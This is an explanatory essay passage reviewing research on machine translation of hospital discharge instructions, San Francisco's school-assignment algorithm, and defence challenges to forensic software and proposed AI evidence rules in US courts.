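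That remark illustrates Cephalo's main tradeoff. The more closely people keep to stored phrases, the easier the translation is to verify, but the less they can say about a particular patient. Robertson argues that in high-stakes settings it may be better for a system to produce nothing than an error the user cannot recognise. This is true of a wrong dose. Leaving out a warning can also harm a patient, but an English-speaking doctor can notice an omission much more easily than an error in the German. The template method therefore seems better for drugs and doses, provided the doctor checks what it leaves out.

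Checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 13.8 minutes on just four or five sentences with Cephalo, compared with 6.5 minutes without it. Clinicians would know which details mattered and could learn the common phrases, but few emergency doctors have 14 minutes for this. Robertson also worries that tools like hers could shift the blame for translation errors onto individual users.

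### Do better models remove the need for it?

Cephalo's base model was a small open-source system, and translation has improved a lot since. The evidence is strongest for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of a sample of 100 instructions to be accurate.

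Results are less consistent for other languages. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. Khoong, who worked on Cephalo, was a co-author. In Russian, according to the review *Beyond translation*, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. At 90% accuracy, a 20-sentence set of instructions would contain about two wrong sentences, though many such errors will be harmless.

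Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) used a stricter benchmark in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, comparing AI translations with the professional ones that hospitals get in routine practice. The AI translations matched the professional ones on some measures in Spanish but were consistently worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap in translation quality between languages. Anyaegbuna (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 22 medical documents in eight languages. The models preserved meaning about as well in Tagalog and Haitian Creole as in languages with far more training data, such as Spanish and Chinese. But this result comes from automatic similarity scores, which can stay high even when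 a translation drops the word "not", so high averages don't rule out rare, dangerous errors.

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found that Google Translate still made such errors in Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. It repeatedly translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. For sentences from hospital discharge records, 46.6% of its translations were inadequate, though the researchers had deliberately included sentences likely to go wrong.

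They also tried having a language model paraphrase the English first, which automates the most common advice to users. In Amharic, this cut the share of high-risk translations by only 3.6 percentage points. Paraphrasing resolved some ambiguities, but it sometimes added details that weren't in the original, and it couldn't help when the translation system lacked the right medical term. Cephalo's advice is more specific, because it points people towards phrases that already have a translation. A professional translation of "antibiotics" in the index would address the insecticide error, and Nigatu and colleagues recommend collecting translations of medical terms.

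So better models weaken the case for Cephalo in Spanish, where they may now translate freely written instructions well enough that its restrictions aren't worth accepting. The case is stronger for languages like Tigrinya, but those languages also tend to have few medical translators who could build the index.

### The human-review rule

US law limits how far a hospital can rely on either kind of tool. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified translator to review a machine translation if the text is technical, has to be accurate, contains non-literal language, or is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access. According to the *Section 1557* page of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the rule applies to any health programme that receives money from the department, which includes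 most hospitals.

The rule requires hospitals to do the review however accurate the model is. In an emergency, an adult accompanying the patient may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives, but the rule makes no similar exception for unreviewed machine translation.

Cephalo would probably not satisfy the rule by itself. Of its 163 templates, 41 have no blanks, so a hospital could have a translator approve them in advance and then use them unchanged. A language model produces the final sentence for the other templates, and the flexible method creates a new machine translation every time, so both would presumably need review.

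Review can still be quick. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) found that AI translations edited by professionals could be as good as fully professional ones or better, and took much less time, according to *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026). Robertson suggests a similar process for sentences that Cephalo's index doesn't cover, in which the doctor would send them to a translator and the finished translation would go into the index for the next patient.

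## School assignment and AI evidence in court

San Francisco's neighbourhoods have long been racially segregated, and so were its schools when children attended the nearest one. In 2011 the school district began using an algorithm to allocate places, and families could apply to any public school in the city. In December 2018 the Board of Education voted to replace the algorithm because segregation had increased and many parents were unhappy.

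To find out what had gone wrong, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi read the district's policy documents, interviewed 13 parents, coded 128 Reddit posts by people who had used the system, and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017 (*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, 2021).

### How the matching works

Families rank as many schools as they like. Each school gives priority to siblings of its current pupils, then to children from areas where schools have the lowest test scores. Children who live nearby also get some priority, and a lottery breaks ties. The district used a variant of an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles, which in effect lets children swap their priorities.

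Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are applying to three schools with one place each:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's choices | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Ben's choices | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Cara's choices | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Priority at Hill | Ana (brother at the school) | Cara (lives nearby) | Ben |
| Priority at Park | Ben (lives nearby) | Ana | Cara |
| Priority at Lake | Ana | Ben | Cara |

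The algorithm repeats three steps until every child has a place:

1. Draw an arrow from each child to their favourite school that still has room, and from each of those schools to the remaining child with the highest priority there.
2. Find a closed loop of arrows. There is always at least one.
3. Give each child in the loop the school their arrow leads to, then remove those children and places.

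In the first round, the arrows run from Ana to Park to Ben to Hill and back to Ana. Ana gets Park and Ben gets Hill, their first choices. In the second round, only Cara and Lake remain, so Cara goes to Lake.

Cara's parents may well be baffled that Ben got the place at Hill, since they live near it and he does not. He got it because Ana, who had the best claim to Hill, preferred Park, where Ben had the best claim. No ranking Cara's parents could have submitted would have changed this.

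Deferred acceptance, another algorithm that economists have proposed for schools, never passes over a child in favour of one with lower priority. In this example it would send Ana to Hill and Ben to Park, their second choices, and Cara would still go to Lake. Top Trading Cycles leaves Ana and Ben better off and Cara no worse off, but its result is harder to justify to Cara's parents.

Economists have a good case for algorithms like these. The rules are explicit, unlike the vague admissions criteria that have led to lawsuits. Families can't get a better place by misstating their preferences, so parents who have time to strategize should have no advantage over those who don't. The economist Parag Pathak also argues that choice pressures unpopular schools to improve and shows districts where to step in. Unlike assignment to the nearest school, choice gives a family in a poor area a way out of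 a weak local school.

### What the algorithm assumes about families

This argument assumes that parents know which schools they want, understand that they should rank them honestly, and can use whatever place they get. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Parents call it "the lottery", and many think it is mostly random, although chance only breaks ties.

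Some people told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others told her to list only two to improve her chances. Within a single round, a shorter list can't improve a child's chances of getting into a school they prefer, so anyone who followed the second piece of advice gave up options without gaining anything. A mathematical proof that gaming the system doesn't work does little to help parents who have never heard of it or don't believe it.

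Families eligible for the priority for underserved areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, while others ranked 11.6. White families ranked 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that better-off families may have been more strategic, but note that priority families may have been confident of getting a top choice. Confidence seems the likelier explanation, since 96% of priority children got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others, and listing more schools isn't a way to game this algorithm. Longer lists may still reflect having more time to look at schools, because the district had 72 elementary programmes and one parent compared touring schools to a full-time job.

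Families may also be allowed to apply to a school they can't easily reach. One mother had a child with special needs and didn't own a car. When a district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill, the mother said she could never manage the walk in the rain. Families who wanted a local school weren't guaranteed a place, because the district had drawn some catchment areas with more children than the school could take.

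Competition didn't raise standards across the district in the way Pathak's argument implies. Parents relied heavily on reputation and on test scores, which partly reflect how well off the pupils are. Some Reddit users said that more advantaged parents dismissed good schools because of racist or class stereotypes. The district blamed the algorithm for "unhealthy competition" that left some schools with 100 pupils and others with nearly 700.

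### Running as specified and still failing

The algorithm satisfies families' preferences as efficiently as the priorities and places allow. But the district's first stated goal was to "reverse the trend of racial isolation", and families' preferences were already divided by race and income. Matching those preferences efficiently produces segregated schools, even with no fault in the software. Many schools ended up more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

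The priority for underserved areas seems to have helped the children it was meant for. Researchers compared schools by the share of third graders who met the state standard in English. On average, that share was 45.0% at the schools where priority children enrolled, 31.6% at their neighbourhood schools and 57.2% at the schools other children attended. By this measure, the schools where priority children enrolled were about halfway between the other two groups. About three quarters of priority children enrolled outside the priority areas, which they couldn't have done under a return to neighbourhood schools. These figures can't separate the effect of the priority from that of being free to apply anywhere, or show whether the children learned more.

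Stronger priority could do little to close the rest of the gap, because nearly all these children already got their first choice. The remaining difference comes mostly from where their families applied. The algorithm met those preferences regardless of the reasons behind them. Parents may have wanted a school close to home, or one where their child wouldn't be the only Black pupil in the class, but they may also have ruled out better-resourced schools because they were too poor to own a car.

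The study can't show how common each case was. Robertson and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation in their sample: only one of the 12 parents who completed the demographic survey had a low income, and none identified as Black.

Despite the 2018 vote, the algorithm was still in use when the paper came out in 2021, while the district worked on a new system. The researchers recommended telling families their chances of admission, making appeals easier and agreeing on community goals before choosing what to optimise. They also pointed out that there are some goals no matching algorithm can achieve. To give underserved children good schools in their own neighbourhoods, for example, a district has to move money and staff.

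### Better information and better ways to ask

In her dissertation, Robertson followed this with a study in Oakland. She and her collaborators interviewed parents, some in Spanish through an interpreter, and four advocates who help particular groups of families. Oakland parents already had three websites for comparing schools. One rates schools out of 10, another gives official statistics such as test scores and suspensions, and the third lets parents filter schools by features such as language programmes. Robertson called the chapter "Not Another School Resource Map". A website can list a school's language programme, but a worried parent may also need someone she trusts to tell her whether her child would be welcome there.

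Robertson also examines the form families fill in. She calls it a "preference language", meaning the way people tell a decision-maker what they need, and proposes three considerations for judging one:

- Expressiveness is the range of needs that people can communicate.
- Cost is the effort it takes to communicate them.
- Collectivism is how far combining individual preferences can achieve goals that people share.

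San Francisco's ranked list does badly on all three. Parents can't use it to say that a school would be fine if there were a bus. Ranking schools sensibly takes weeks of research. A family that would happily choose an integrated school if other families did too can't make its choice depend on theirs.

These aims can conflict because a form that lets parents explain more will usually take longer to complete. Robertson and colleagues suggested asking families how much they care about factors such as distance and language programmes. That would be easier than researching dozens of schools, and parents in the interviews already compared schools this way. But if the district used the answers to rank schools for each family, parents might distrust that algorithm too, and errors or gaps in the district's data would make the ranking less accurate.

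### Software that defendants didn't choose

Unlike a physician, who can withhold a doubtful translation, a public defender (a lawyer the state provides for people who can't afford one) has to deal with whatever software the police or a forensic laboratory used. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 public defenders and four technical or legal specialists who worked with them about challenging such software in American courts.

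The study covers software that the government uses to help convict people, including facial recognition, gunshot detection, licence plate readers and tools for matching fingerprints or the marks left by firearms. It concentrates on facial recognition and probabilistic genotyping, which laboratories use on DNA samples too mixed or degraded to interpret by hand. For a sample with three contributors, the genotyping software might calculate this likelihood ratio:

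P(DNA evidence | defendant and two unknown people) / P(DNA evidence | three unknown people)

A ratio of 10,000 means the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he didn't. It doesn't mean the odds are 10,000 to 1 that he contributed. If a million people could equally well have left the DNA and nothing else points to him, the chance that he contributed is only about 1%.

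Defenders said that jurors take a big ratio for certainty, and one interviewee gave the example of 800 octillion. At that size, the number of other possible suspects hardly matters, and the result's reliability depends on whether the software and the analyst's inputs are right, which the ratio doesn't measure. The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A defence lawyer might want to know how it changes if one of the unknown people is the defendant's brother, who shares much of his DNA, but laboratories often ran only the hypotheses that the prosecution proposed.

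### Why the defence rarely gets to test it

Some defenders never learn that software was involved. Several interviewees thought police deliberately hid their use of facial recognition. Lab reports sometimes gave a likelihood ratio without mentioning the genotyping software that produced it, so a lawyer who didn't know the difference could mistake it for an ordinary DNA result.

Defenders who do find out may discover that the information they need doesn't exist. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said police kept only the first eight of roughly 200 facial recognition results. Defenders also wanted the tools tested in conditions like those in their own cases, such as gunshot detection among tall buildings and loud traffic, and tested by people with no stake in the product.

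Companies withheld other information as trade secrets. One made experts sign an agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling a court about a fault they had found. When the defence asked for an analysis to be rerun, some laboratories told the prosecution about the request, revealing the defence's strategy.

The defence may have no legal way to challenge facial recognition. An officer picks a likely face from the software's list, and a detective shows a witness that person's photo with five others. If the witness picks it, the police make an arrest, and the prosecution presents the witness's identification at trial, not the software's result. Admissibility hearings cover only evidence that a party plans to use at trial, so the defence usually can't challenge the search. One defender had asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative uses, but most refused. Yet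 the witness's choice is hardly independent of the software, which had searched a database for faces that looked like the culprit's.

When a challenge began to look serious, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This was usually good for the client, and defenders felt obliged to accept it, but they learned nothing they could use for the next client. Rulings in favour of the software are therefore weak evidence that it works, because the cases most likely to expose its faults may never reach a ruling.

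Defenders who got as far as a hearing said many judges trusted machines or deferred to the police. Some judges admitted genotyping results because they treated them like ordinary DNA evidence, although scientists still dispute how reliable the software is on complex mixtures. All the public defenders said they needed expert witnesses to explain such issues. But many experts work for the software companies or the government, and in one area those willing to help weren't paid until the case ended.

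Jin and Salehi spoke only to people on the defence side, and a judge or laboratory analyst might describe the same cases differently. Their study shows how hard it is to question the software but doesn't measure how often it is wrong. Most of the obstacles would still matter even if the software were excellent, because nobody in court could establish that it was.

They recommend that governments require independent testing before anyone uses such software in a criminal case, better records of how it is developed and used, and policies that cover investigative leads as well as trial evidence. They also want defenders to help design the tests. That would be useful because defenders know which conditions come up in real cases, but many of them already have far more cases than guidelines recommend.

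### Rules on machine-generated evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when someone who isn't an expert presents AI output. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" to run a facial recognition search but has no idea how the system works.

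In August 2025 the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

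In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now, but it revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Under the accompanying note, judges should consider several things the defenders had complained about, including whether anyone tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. Defenders could make good use of that list. But an expert usually presents genotyping results, so the results already fall under Rule 702, and defenders say judges admit them anyway.

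No version of the rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, which also include a draft rule on deepfakes.

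The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He argues that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A witness generally can't repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and courts could then use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The committee thinks hearsay law fits AI poorly, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin's approach would work well for the officer's testimony, but it is less clear how exceptions written for human statements would help a judge assess a genotyping program.

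Both proposals govern what a party presents in court. If police use facial recognition to choose a photo and the prosecution presents only the witness who picked out that photo, neither proposal would give the defence a way to challenge the search.
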